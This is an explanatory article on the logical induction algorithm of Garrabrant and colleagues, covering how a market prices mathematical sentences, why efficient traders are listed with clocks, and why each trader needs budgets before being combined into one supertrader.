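# Combining infinitely many traders into one: budgets and weighted mixtures in logical induction

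## The market, the traders and what the combined trader must do

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as proofs come in. It treats each probability as a market price, and the prices must prevent any betting strategy that a computer can produce reasonably quickly from winning unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor (2016) stated this condition in *Logical Induction* and built an algorithm that meets it. Infinitely many strategies could be used to bet against the prices, so the algorithm merges them into one and sets prices that limit what the merged strategy can win.

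### Being unsure about arithmetic

Nobody knows the $10^{100}$th digit of pi. The record calculation took a server nearly 110 days and reached 314 trillion digits, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). The number 314 trillion has only 15 digits, while $10^{100}$ has 101. Most people would still give each possible digit a probability of about one tenth, as Yuan (2016) remarks in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, even though the definition of pi already determines the digit. They are unsure because they lack the computing time to find it, and this kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty.

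Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", which we can call φ. Suppose φ is true. Then "1+1=2" implies φ, and the laws of probability never let a statement be less probable than something that implies it. So anyone who obeys those laws must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation forces the probability of φ down to zero. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must therefore already know the result of every calculation.

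The usual defence of the probability laws is a betting argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Someone whose probabilities break the laws will accept a "Dutch book", a package of bets that is certain to lose money. This test is too harsh for a reasoner with limited computing time, because a bookie can exploit a single logical fact that the reasoner has not worked out yet. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the test but counted only bookies with limited computing time. Their shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents the result as a weaker form of the "no Dutch book" rule.

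### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

The market trades shares in the sentences of a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A share in a sentence φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On day $n$ the market sets a price $P_n(\varphi)$, a rational number between 0 and 1, and traders can buy or sell any amount at that price. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Formally, a market is a computable sequence $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ of such price lists. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero on any one day, so a computer can write out the whole list.

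The market gets information about which sentences are true from a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing series of finite sets of sentences, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \cdots$, where $D_n$ contains everything proved by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains all theorems of Peano arithmetic that have a proof of at most $n$ characters. Another example is a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. The process is slow, and a good market should predict its results.

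Many sentences are undecided on any given day, and some are never decided, so the value of a share needs a definition that does not depend on a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues define it using worlds, which assign true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and respects "and", "or", "not" and the other logical connectives. It need not meet any other condition. For example, a world in which "1+1=2" is false can be plausible until the deductive process produces that equation or sentences that imply it by propositional logic, because propositional logic treats the equation as a single atom. But no plausible world makes both φ and "not φ" true.

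The standard is deliberately weak so that a computer can check in finite time whether a given assignment of truth values to a finite list of sentences fits with $D_n$. No program can do this in general for full arithmetic. As $D_n$ grows over time, worlds drop out of the plausible set and none come back.

### Traders and what their holdings are worth

A trading strategy for day $n$ is a formula of the form

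$$T_n = \xi_1\,(\varphi_1 - P_n(\varphi_1)) + \cdots + \xi_k\,(\varphi_k - P_n(\varphi_k)).$$

Each bracket represents one share of a sentence minus its price that day. The coefficient $\xi_i$ is the number of shares to buy, and a negative number means selling. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a strategy buys three shares of φ at 40 cents and sells two shares of another sentence, ψ, at 30 cents. It pays 1.20 dollars and receives 60 cents, so the trade is recorded as $-0.6 + 3\varphi - 2\psi$. Every trade is worth zero at that day's prices, so any profit has to come later, as plausible worlds are ruled out.

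The coefficients may depend on all prices up to and including day $n$, but only continuously. In practice, a trader builds them from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and a form of division that never divides by zero. The rule "buy below 60 cents, sell above" is not allowed because it jumps at 60 cents. A trader can approximate it by moving gradually from buying to selling over a small interval of prices. The restriction is needed for the last step of the algorithm, which has to find prices that leave a trader almost nothing to gain.

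A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is efficient if a program can write out the strategy for day $n$ in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially in $n$ (like $n^2$ or $5n^7$, but not $2^n$). The program writes the strategy as a formula before the day's prices are filled in. The polynomial bound isn't essential, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a narrower class of traders would give a "dumber" inductor with a better running time.

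A plausible value of a trader on day $n$ is the total worth of the cash and shares it has accumulated so far, measured in some world that is plausible that day. A share is worth one dollar if its sentence is true in that world and nothing otherwise. A trader usually has several plausible values on the same day.

An example, adapted from the same paper, shows how they move. Take two sentences φ and ψ such that arithmetic can prove "φ or ψ" but can never settle φ or ψ individually. A trader that has bet on "φ or ψ" looks at how far the two prices together fall short of one dollar. Each day it buys

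$$10 \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - P_n(\varphi) - P_n(\psi))$$

shares of each sentence. If the prices add up to a dollar or more, it does nothing.

On day 1 the deductive process outputs nothing about either sentence. The prices are 20 cents for φ and 30 cents for ψ, which leaves a shortfall of 50 cents, so the trader buys five shares of each for 2.50 dollars in total. Its holdings are $-2.5 + 5\varphi + 5\psi$. On day 2 the process outputs "φ or ψ". The prices are now 30 and 40 cents, the shortfall is 30 cents, and the trader buys three more shares of each for 2.10 dollars in total. It now holds $-4.6 + 8\varphi + 8\psi$. A world fixes the truth of every sentence, but the value of this portfolio depends only on φ and ψ, so there are four cases.

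| World | Value after day 1 (dollars) | Value after day 2 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| φ true, ψ true | 7.50 | 11.40 |
| φ true, ψ false | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| φ false, ψ true | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| φ false, ψ false | −2.50 | −4.60, no longer plausible |

After day 1, all four worlds are plausible and the trader might be down 2.50 dollars. After day 2, the world in the bottom row is no longer plausible, because "φ or ψ" is false there. The trader is now ahead by at least 3.40 dollars in every plausible world, although neither of its sentences is ever proved.

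### Exploitation and the logical induction criterion

Collect all of a trader's plausible values, from every day and every world that was plausible on that day, into one set:

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}.$$

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. In other words, the trader's possible gains are unlimited, while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount.

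In the simplest case, a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process first outputs the equation on day $t$, the trader's largest plausible loss is 50 cents for each of the $t-1$ days before. From day $t$ onward, it is ahead in every plausible world by 50 cents for each day it has traded. It exploits the market because its plausible gains grow without limit while its plausible losses stay bounded. A second trader buys one share a day, also at 50 cents, of a sentence that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. After $n$ days it is up $n/2$ dollars in some plausible worlds and down $n/2$ dollars in others. This does not meet the definition of exploitation, because its potential losses are unlimited too.

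A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives nearly the same condition, that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes the market as a prediction market that pays off whenever a theorem prover proves a sentence. That is a good first picture, but it doesn't account for the two-sentence trader's gains. Neither φ nor ψ ever pays, yet if the prices stayed at 30 and 40 cents, the trader would gain at least 90 cents a day in every plausible world and would exploit the market.

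The same trader also shows roughly how much error the criterion tolerates. Let $g_n$ be the shortfall on day $n$. The trader buys $10g_n$ shares of each sentence for $10g_n(1-g_n)$ dollars. That day's trade gains $10g_n^2$ dollars in a world where exactly one sentence is true and $10g_n(1+g_n)$ dollars where both are true. If the deductive process never rules out that both are true, the trader's best plausible value grows without limit exactly when the shortfalls add up to infinity. A shortfall of $1/n$ dollars on day $n$ is therefore too much, even though it tends to zero, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ has no finite sum. This particular trader could not exploit a shortfall of $1/n^2$, whose sum is finite. So a logical inductor may misprice a sentence badly for a long time, but not by an infinite total in a way that some efficient trader can detect.

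This is why a condition about money also constrains reasoning. If an efficient program can spot a pattern in the truth values of sentences, a trader can bet on the pattern, and the market must adjust its prices to it or keep losing money. Yuan uses the digits of pi as an example. If the market kept pricing "this distant digit is a 7" well away from ten cents, a trader could bet on digit after digit and profit on average. Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that a good reasoner about logic should have. They designed their algorithm for only two, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and then proved that versions of the other ten follow.

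### One trader in place of all of them

The market must still find such prices. This is fairly easy for any single trader, because its strategies are continuous and the market can set prices at which the trader has next to nothing to gain. But every trader faces the same prices. The two-sentence trader stops trading once the prices of φ and ψ add up to a dollar or more. Another trader, betting that the sentences cannot both be true, might sell both until the sum is a dollar or less. Only a sum of exactly one dollar stops both from trading, and infinitely many other traders add their own conditions on the prices.

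Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the traders with a single supertrader, which they call TradingFirm. It must be computable, and it must exploit every sequence of prices that at least one efficient trader exploits. The requirement covers every possible sequence because the supertrader's recipe has to be in place before the prices exist.

Given such a supertrader, it is enough to choose prices that it does not exploit. If some efficient trader exploited those prices, the supertrader would too, so no efficient trader exploits them and the market is a logical inductor. Oscar Cunningham, in a comment under Yuan's post, calls the combined trader a "super-bookie" and adds that it is computable but not efficient. It doesn't need to be efficient, because the criterion limits the traders' computing time but not the market's. The market can therefore simulate a supertrader that is slower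 than every trader it combines.

The construction has five steps.

1. List the efficient traders. One program has to generate all of them, one after another, without missing any.
2. Limit the losses of each trader with a budget, the most it may lose in any plausible world. The original paper gives this job to a subroutine called Budgeter.
3. Weight the budgeted traders by positive factors that shrink quickly along the list, so that the losses of all of them together stay finite.
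4. Add the weighted trades. The sum is the supertrader, and on day $n$ only the first $n$ traders on the list take part, which keeps the calculation finite.
5. Set the day's prices so that the supertrader's trade can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. A subroutine called MarketMaker searches for them.

Each day, the algorithm uses its past prices to compute the supertrader's next strategy, then sets prices against that strategy. At these prices, the supertrader can gain at most half a dollar on day 1, a quarter on day 2, an eighth on day 3 and so on. Its total gains never exceed one dollar, so its plausible values have an upper bound and it cannot exploit the market.

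A trader need not have an opinion about whether any statement is true. It can compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, without knowing what φ means. The weights in the third step are fixed from the start. A trader that does well can stake more later, because its winnings add to what its budget lets it lose. Outside descriptions sometimes make the traders sound like forecasters. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), for example, departs from the construction on both points when it describes a logical inductor as assigning weights to algorithms that put probabilities on statements, and raising the weights of those that have done well.

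Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and its running time abysmal. Soares, announcing the work for MIRI in *New paper* (2016), calls it "theoretical rather than practical" and likens it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. A computer could in principle carry out the logical induction algorithm, since each day's prices take only a finite, though very long, calculation.

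## Listing every efficient trader

The supertrader needs a complete list of efficient traders. Listing all programs is easy, because a program is a string of bits and one can write out the strings in order of length. Most of these programs do not describe a trader, and many that do are too slow. No program can pick out exactly the ones that write a valid strategy for each day $n$ in polynomial time.

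### Why a program cannot pick out the fast programs

*Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) proves this for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Gajser's construction also works for traders. Given any program H, we can build a program G that runs H for $n$ steps on day $n$. If H is still running after those steps, G writes the empty trade, which buys and sells nothing, and stops. If H has finished, G loops forever.

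G is fast every day if H never finishes, but gets stuck from some day on if H does finish. A test for whether G runs in polynomial time would therefore reveal whether H ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every H.

The supertrader needs only a list, not a test, and some collections have a list but no test. For example, one can list the programs that halt by running all programs side by side and printing each one when it stops. But the same construction also rules out a list of exactly the polynomial-time programs. Given such a list, one could run H while watching for G to appear on it. Either H would halt or G would appear, which would again settle whether H halts.

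Machines that always halt can be just as hard to classify as machines that might loop forever. Spector (2011), in *Polynomial Turing machines*, describes machines that each work through a series of computations for $n$ steps, then idle for another $2^n$ steps if one of the computations finished exactly at the last step. Such a machine runs in polynomial time exactly when some computation in the series never ends. Spector shows that deciding whether this happens is harder than the halting problem, so even a device that could solve the halting problem could not decide it in general. In a later message to the same mailing list, under the same title, he says he seems to have rediscovered a method that Petr Hájek published in 1979.

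Even if each program came with a stated limit, such as $n^2 + 50$ steps on day $n$, no program could always check whether the limit holds. Gajser shows that for machines with several tapes, no algorithm can verify any limit that always allows at least $n+1$ steps. For one-tape machines, an algorithm can verify simple limits that grow more slowly than $n \log n$, but machines that meet such limits can answer only yes-or-no questions that need a fixed amount of memory. A program also cannot always work out the right limit for itself. Sidles, in *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?*, reports a proof by Emanuele Viola that no algorithm can decide whether a machine's running time grows no faster than $n^k$, even when the machine is known to run in polynomial time.

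### A clock for every program

The solution is to enforce a time limit on programs instead of checking whether they meet one. This works because a trader is efficient if at least one fast program describes it, even if other programs for the same trader are slow. Suppose we change G so that, once H has finished, it idles for $2^n$ steps and then writes the empty trade. G may now be slow, but it describes the trader that never trades, which a much faster program also describes. The list can therefore leave out slow programs, and even some fast ones, as long as it includes at least one program for every efficient trader.

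Garrabrant and colleagues build the list in their Proposition 5.3.1, using a trick they call standard. *On the consistency of P=NP with fragments of ZFC* uses a variant of it and credits Baker, Gill and Solovay. The trick goes as follows.

1. List all pairs $(M_k, f_k)$ of a Turing machine and a polynomial with whole-number coefficients.
2. To find the strategy of entry $k$ for day $n$, run $M_k$ on the input $n$ for at most $f_k(n)$ steps.
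3. If $M_k$ has finished by then and has written a valid strategy for day $n$, use that strategy.
4. Otherwise, use the empty trade for that day.

The first step numbers the machines and the polynomials separately and goes through the pairs along diagonals: (1,1), then (2,1) and (1,2), then (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3), and so on. Every pair then appears after a finite time, as the definition of an enumeration in the lecture notes *Day36 Enumerability Reduction* requires. The second step can be carried out because a limited run always ends. As the article *Rice's theorem* points out, running a program for five steps shows whether it halts in five steps. The third step only has to check that a finite formula uses the permitted operations and no prices from after day $n$.

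The table shows five pairs, with invented step counts. Program A buys one share of "1+1=2". Program B tries all $2^n$ combinations of truth values for $n$ sentences before buying a share. Program C outputs a rule that jumps from buying to selling at 60 cents, which is not a valid strategy.

| Program | Steps needed on day $n$ | Steps allowed | Resulting trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $n + 40$ | $n^2 + 50$ | Buys one share every day |
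| A | $n + 40$ | $n + 50$ | Buys one share every day (same trader) |
| A | $n + 40$ | $n^2$ | Does nothing on days 1 to 6, then buys one share a day |
| B | $2^n$ | $n^2 + 50$ | Buys on days 1 to 6, then times out every day |
| C | $n + 40$ | $n^2 + 50$ | Never trades |

**Every entry is efficient.** To produce the strategy for day $n$, a program calculates $f_k(n)$, runs $M_k$ for at most that many steps and checks the result. In that time, $M_k$ can write at most $f_k(n)$ symbols, so the check takes polynomial time too. The lecture slides *Time Complexity* show how to build a clock that enforces the step limit by running a second machine alongside the first as a timer. According to *Polynomial running times for polynomial-time oracle machines* (2017), the machine with a clock takes about as long as the original, because a machine can count out a polynomial number of steps with little extra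 work.

**Every efficient trader appears.** By definition, an efficient trader has a machine $M$ and a polynomial $p$ such that $M$ writes the trader's strategy for each day $n$ within $p(n)$ steps. The coefficients of $p$ can be whole numbers, since rounding them up only raises the limit. The list includes every pair of a machine and such a polynomial, so it includes $(M, p)$. $M$ finishes in time with valid output every day, so this entry makes exactly the trader's trades.

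Neither half of the proof requires knowing in advance which machines are fast. Saiiiira (2011), in *is poly time functions class recursively enumerable*, asked other programmers whether a list of this kind exists for polynomial-time functions. One of them first answered no, arguing that the list would have to reveal whether a fast program solves the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), which nobody knew. The same programmer later withdrew the objection. If no such program exists, the list never contains one, and nobody has to prove that none exists to write down the next entry.

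### Why duplicates do no harm

Every efficient trader appears in the list infinitely often, because every limit high enough for its program gives the same trader, as do other programs that write the same strategies. The supertrader needs only one copy. Extra copies increase that trader's share of the total weight, but the weights along the whole list still have a finite sum.

Comparing entries would not remove all the duplicates, because no program can always tell whether two entries agree on every day. For any program H, a trader can run H for $n$ steps on day $n$, buy one share if H has finished, and otherwise do nothing. This trader never trades if and only if H never halts, so a program that could always tell whether it duplicates the trader that does nothing would solve the halting problem.

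### One new trader a day

To keep each day's sum finite, Garrabrant and colleagues let entry $k$ start trading on day $k$. If $T^k_n$ is its strategy for day $n$, the supertrader uses

$$S^k_n = \begin{cases} T^k_n & \text{if } n \ge k,\\ 0 & \text{if } n < k. \end{cases}$$

Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, sums this up as using more of the traders each day.

A trader that exploits the market must still do so after losing its first $k-1$ days. Compare the original trader with the late starter in any world $W$, on any day $n \ge k$. They differ only by the missing trades:

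$$W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T^k_i\Big) - W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} S^k_i\Big) = W\Big(\sum_{i < k} T^k_i\Big).$$

Each share bought or sold gains or loses at most one dollar, so the right-hand side lies between $-c$ and $c$, where $c$ is the total number of shares the original trader bought or sold before day $k$. This number is finite, and it is the same for every world and every later day. (Garrabrant and colleagues use a slightly larger constant that also counts the cash.)

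Suppose the original trader exploits the market and is never worth less than $-L$ dollars in any plausible world. The late starter is worth zero before day $k$ and at least $-L-c$ dollars afterwards, so its losses are also limited. The original is worth at most $c$ dollars before day $k$, so skipping those days reduces the gains by at most $c$ dollars and leaves them unlimited. The late starter therefore exploits the market too.

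Suppose the two-sentence trader from the earlier example is entry 3 on the list. The late-starting version misses days 1 and 2, when the original buys 16 shares in total, so $c = 16$. In each world still plausible after day 2, the missed trades are worth either 3.40 or 11.40 dollars, and the late starter stays behind the original by that amount.

The proof would work with any timetable that admits finitely many entries a day and eventually admits each one. For example, admitting entry $k$ on day $2^k$ would shorten each day's sum, but traders would start much later.

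### Which class of traders to list

The same recipe works for other time limits. Limits of the form $cn + c$ would list the linear-time traders, and limits of the form $2^{cn}$ would list the exponential-time traders. A narrower class of traders gives a faster but "dumber" inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because combining polynomial-time calculations gives another polynomial-time calculation. They need this property in their proof that prices converge, which uses a trader that buys a sentence when its price is low and sells when it is high. To avoid holding more than one share, the trader keeps track of its earlier trades, so its strategy for day $n$ takes $3n+2$ equations to define. The day numbers in these equations get longer as $n$ grows, so writing the equations out takes slightly more than linear time.

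Polynomial time also depends less on the kind of computer. According to the lecture slides *CS332 Lec17* (2026), a one-tape machine can simulate a machine with several tapes, but $t(n)$ steps may become on the order of $t(n)^2$ steps. A trader that runs in linear time on one machine can therefore take quadratic time on another, while a polynomial-time trader stays polynomial on both.

No computable list contains every computable trader. Given any computable list of traders, we can define a new trader that on day $n$ buys one more share of "1+1=2" than trader $n$ on the list does. The new trader is computable because the list is, but it isn't on the list, since it differs from trader $n$ on day $n$. The same construction applied to the list of efficient traders gives a trader that is computable but not efficient.

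Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest a variation in which traders look up prices while they run and then output finished trades. Putting clocks on these traders takes more care. *Polynomial running times for polynomial-time oracle machines* proves that one cannot, in general, put a clock on machines that consult an outside source of answers if their time limit may depend on the length of those answers. The original definition avoids this problem because a trader outputs its formula before it has access to the day's prices. A time limit that depends only on $n$ would also avoid it.

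One could also list the traders without clocks. An answer in the thread that Saiiiira started mentions implicit complexity, a field that looks for logical or programming rules that keep every program within a class such as polynomial time. If a language with such rules could express every efficient trader, listing its programs would be enough.

### Program length and position in the list

Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify the order of the list, but they note that the algorithm's running time depends heavily on it. The natural choice is to write each pair as a bit string and sort the strings by length. Strings that do not describe a pair count as the trader that never trades.

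Limits of the form $n^j + j$ are enough, because every polynomial stays below one of them for all $n \ge 1$. The string can therefore specify the clock with a single whole number, $j$.

Let $L$ be the number of bits in the string for a machine and its clock. The number of shorter strings, including the empty one, is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{L-1} = 2^L - 1.$$

The strings of $L$ bits therefore occupy positions $2^L$ to $2^{L+1} - 1$, which are of the order of $2^L$. Going through the pairs along diagonals puts long programs later in the list. Machine number $i$ with the first polynomial comes at about position $i^2/2$, so a machine whose own code has $L$ bits comes at a position of the order of $2^{2L}$.

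Someone interested in a particular trader can put it first, and the proofs still hold. But no order can move all the programs of a given length near the front. There are $2^L$ strings of $L$ bits, so at least half of them must come after position $2^{L-1}$.

Ten characters of ordinary text take 80 bits. A program and clock of that length are at about position $10^{24}$, so under the start-day rule the trader they describe makes its first trade on about day $10^{24}$, unless a shorter program describes the same trader. Each additional bit doubles the wait, which is one reason a logical inductor can learn slowly.

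## Why losses must be limited before traders are added together

The simplest supertrader would give every trader on the list a positive weight and add up the weighted trades. This fails because a trader that loses money fast enough can wipe out the profits of all the others.

### How a weighted sum fails

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and the deductive process outputs the equation on day 1. Trader A buys two shares a day, gaining 1 dollar each day. Trader B sells $2^{n+1}$ shares on day $n$, losing $2^n$ dollars that day. Both traders are efficient, since A's order never changes and B's order for day $n$ is a number with only $n+2$ binary digits. Suppose also that A has a weight of 1/2 and B has a weight of 1/4.

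| Day | A's total (dollars) | B's total (dollars) | Weighted sum (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −6 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | −62 | −13.00 |
| 10 | 10 | −2,046 | −506.50 |
| 20 | 20 | −2,097,150 | −524,277.50 |

A exploits this market, but the sum does not, because its losses have no limit.

A price set against this sum would be even worse than 50 cents. On day 10 the sum sells 511 more shares of "1+1=2" than it buys, whatever the price. The price-setting step must keep the sum's gain at or below $2^{-10}$ dollars in every world, including worlds where the equation is false, so it can price the equation at no more than about two millionths of a dollar. A would then buy two shares for almost nothing and gain nearly 2 dollars that day.

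A smaller weight for B only delays the failure. If B's weight is $2^{-40}$, less than a trillionth, the sum is still down about 2,023 dollars after 50 days. In general, if A has weight $v$ and B has weight $w$, the sum after $n$ days is

$$v\,n - w\,(2^{n+1} - 2),$$

which falls without limit for every positive $w$.

Other traders on the list might offset B's losses. The full list contains B's opposite, which buys whatever B sells, and the two would cancel if they had equal weights. But a rule that gave every trader the same weight as its opposite would cancel all of them, including A, so the supertrader would never trade.

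*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the logical induction method to predicting sequences of observations and gives a condition under which a weighted sum of traders works. When each trader's weight is multiplied by the most that trader can lose, the results must add up to a finite total. If trader $k$ could never lose more than a known amount of $\ell_k$ dollars, weights of $2^{-k}/\ell_k$ would satisfy this condition, since the total would be at most 1 dollar. No positive weight is small enough for B, because its possible losses have no limit.

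### Why unlimited gains are not enough

We can't avoid the problem by changing the definition of exploitation so that a trader needs only unlimited gains and may risk any amount, because no market could then satisfy the criterion. Suppose arithmetic never settles some sentence, and every day one trader buys a share of it while another sells one. At a price of $p$, the buyer's trade gains $1-p$ dollars in worlds where the sentence is true, and the seller's gains $p$ dollars in worlds where it is false. These gains add up to 1 dollar a day, so at least one of the two traders has unlimited plausible gains, whatever the prices.

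The same thing can happen with sentences that do get settled. *Notes on Doubling Strategies* (McDonald, 2006) analyses a gambler who bets 1 dollar on a fair coin and doubles the stake after every loss until the first win. That win always leaves the gambler 1 dollar ahead, but $N$ losses in a row cost $2^N-1$ dollars. For example, three losses cost $1+2+4=7$ dollars, and winning the fourth bet then gains 8 dollars. With a limit of ten bets, the gambler wins 1 dollar with probability 1023/1024 and loses 1,023 dollars with probability 1/1024, so the average gain is zero. McDonald shows that the average gain rises to 1 dollar if the gambler can keep betting forever with unlimited funds.

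A trader can do the same with statements such as "this distant digit of pi is even". It buys two shares at 50 cents each, waits for the deductive process to reveal the digit, and doubles its order after each loss. After a win it starts again with two shares. If the digits behave like coin flips, 50 cents is the right price, yet the trader keeps winning forever, and each win recovers the losses since the last win and adds 1 dollar. Its losses also have no limit, because occasionally a losing run costs more than the trader has ever won, so the criterion doesn't count it as exploiting the market. Mathematical finance rules out doubling strategies in the same way, by requiring that a strategy's losses have a limit.

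The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' convergence proof buys low and sells high. They also describe a reckless version that trades first 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 and so on. Suppose it buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, and the sentence is never settled. While the trader holds a batch, its holdings are worth least in a plausible world where the sentence is false.

| Shares in batch | Cost (dollars) | Lowest plausible value while holding the batch (dollars) | Value after selling (dollars) |
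|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| 100 | 40 | −38 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 400 | −378 | 222 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | −3,778 | 2,222 |

Every batch makes a profit, but the possible loss along the way keeps growing, so this trader does not exploit the market. The version that never holds more than one share does exploit it, because it gains 20 cents each time the price swings up and is never down by more than 40 cents. The criterion therefore still rules out prices that swing forever, even though the version with growing possible losses does not count as exploiting the market.

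### Alternatives to a budget

The supertrader has to match only traders with limited losses, but we can't list just those traders. No program can always tell which ones they are, again because of the halting problem. If a trader starts selling one share of "1+1=2" a day once a program H has halted, its losses in the 50-cent market are limited if and only if H never halts.

Whether a trader's losses are limited also depends on the prices, which do not exist yet when we make the list. Consider a trader that sells $\max(0,\,0.9-P_n)$ shares of "1+1=2" each day, where $P_n$ is that day's price. If the price stays at 95 cents, the trader never trades, but if it stays at 50 cents, the trader sells 0.4 shares a day and, once the deductive process has output "1+1=2", loses 20 cents a day.

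Keeping only traders whose losses are limited at all possible prices would remove some that exploit particular markets. For an unsettled sentence φ, suppose a trader buys $10\max(0,\,0.4-P_n(\varphi))$ shares on each day n and sells $10\max(0,\,P_n(\varphi)-0.6)$. If the price alternates between 30 and 70 cents, the trader repeatedly buys one share and sells it the next day for a profit of 40 cents, so it exploits the market. If the price stays at 30 cents, it buys a share every day, and its possible losses have no limit.

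Keeping all the traders but shrinking their trades over time also causes problems. If every trade on day $n$ is multiplied by $2^{-n}$, Trader A gains $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots$, which never exceeds 1 dollar, so it no longer exploits the market. Trader B still loses 1 dollar a day. Shrinking the trades faster doesn't help, because an efficient trader has time to write numbers with $n^2$ or $n^3$ digits and can lose $2^{n^2}$ or $2^{n^3}$ dollars on day $n$. Dividing by $n$ instead leaves A with unlimited gains of $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ dollars. But a trader that gains $1/n$ dollars on day $n$ also exploits the market, and dividing its trades by $n$ reduces its gains to $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \cdots$, which stays below 2 dollars, so it no longer does.

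A third option is to expel traders that lose money. Expelling them at the first possible loss is too strict. The two-sentence trader from the earlier example might have been down 2.50 dollars after day 1, but it was later ahead in every plausible world.

Expelling a trader only after it has lost more than the permitted amount is too late, because a single trade can lose far more than that. Suppose a trader sells $2^{n^2}$ shares of "1+1=2" at 50 cents on day $n$. The list contains infinitely many copies of this trader. The copy at position $k$ starts on day $k$ and loses $2^{k^2-1}$ dollars before anyone can expel it. Even with a weight of $2^{-10}$, the copy at position 10 would cost the supertrader $2^{89}$ dollars, and later copies would cost more. Nothing guarantees that gains elsewhere will cover these losses. Hedge and similar methods for combining forecasters avoid this problem by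 assuming that a forecaster can lose only a limited amount in each round.

A trader's losses must be limited before it trades. If a trade could lose more than the trader has left, a budget makes the trade smaller, much as a clock limits a program's running time.

### Why each trader needs more than one budget

A budget that is too small can stop a good trader. Suppose a market keeps pricing a sentence at 50 cents, even after the deductive process outputs it on day 101. A trader that buys one share a day could be down 50 dollars after day 100, but its gains then grow without limit. With a budget of 51 dollars, it trades exactly as before. With a budget of 50 dollars, it has to stop after day 100 because it could have lost the whole budget. Its 100 shares are later worth 100 dollars, so its gain stays at 50 dollars.

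Every trader that exploits the market has a limit on its losses, but no program can always calculate a safe budget in advance. Suppose a market charges 50 cents a share for every sentence, and for each sentence φ there is a trader that buys one share of φ a day. If φ is provable and the deductive process settles it on day $t$, the trader's largest possible loss is $(t-1)/2$ dollars. Now suppose a program could calculate, for every φ, a budget $b$ that covers this loss whenever φ is provable. Then $t$ would be at most $2b+1$, so we could find out whether φ is provable by running the deductive process for $2b+1$ days. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic.

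Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove only that for each trader that exploits the market, some budget is large enough. Since they cannot say which one, they include a separate copy of every trader for each budget of 1, 2, 3, … dollars. Copies with small budgets may have to stop trading, but every copy whose budget exceeds the original's largest possible loss makes the same trades as the original. IssaRice, in *Logical inductor construction*, suggests that any set of budgets, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, …, would work if it has no upper limit and is easy to list.

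Kosoy also combines copies with every whole-number budget. The algorithm in *bounded oracle induction* instead picks one budget at random, choosing $b$ with probability $2^{-b}$.

### A budget of one dollar for everyone

It seems that we could give every entry on the list a budget of 1 dollar and skip the extra copies. Suppose a trader exploits the market and never loses as much as 1,000 dollars. A copy that makes one thousandth of each trade never loses as much as 1 dollar and still has unlimited gains. This scaled-down copy is also efficient, so it is already on the list.

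This argument fails only because the start-day rule makes the scaled-down copy miss some early trades. Take a trader that gains $2^n$ dollars on each odd day $n$ and risks that amount on an unsettled sentence the next day. Its plausible value never falls below zero, because it risks only money it has just won. Suppose the copy scaled down to one thousandth is entry 100 on the list. It starts on day 100 by risking $2^{99}/1000$ dollars without having won anything first, so a budget of 1 dollar stops it almost at once. Scaling down further may not help, because a smaller factor usually needs a longer program, which comes later on the list and misses more days.

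One solution is to let all scaled-down copies of a trader start on the same day as the original. Each copy's largest loss is then the original's largest loss scaled down, so some copy is small enough never to lose more than 1 dollar. This is equivalent to using separate budgets, except for how much weight each copy gets, because a trader scaled down to $1/b$ with a budget of 1 dollar makes exactly $1/b$ of the trades that the full-sized trader makes with a budget of $b$ dollars.

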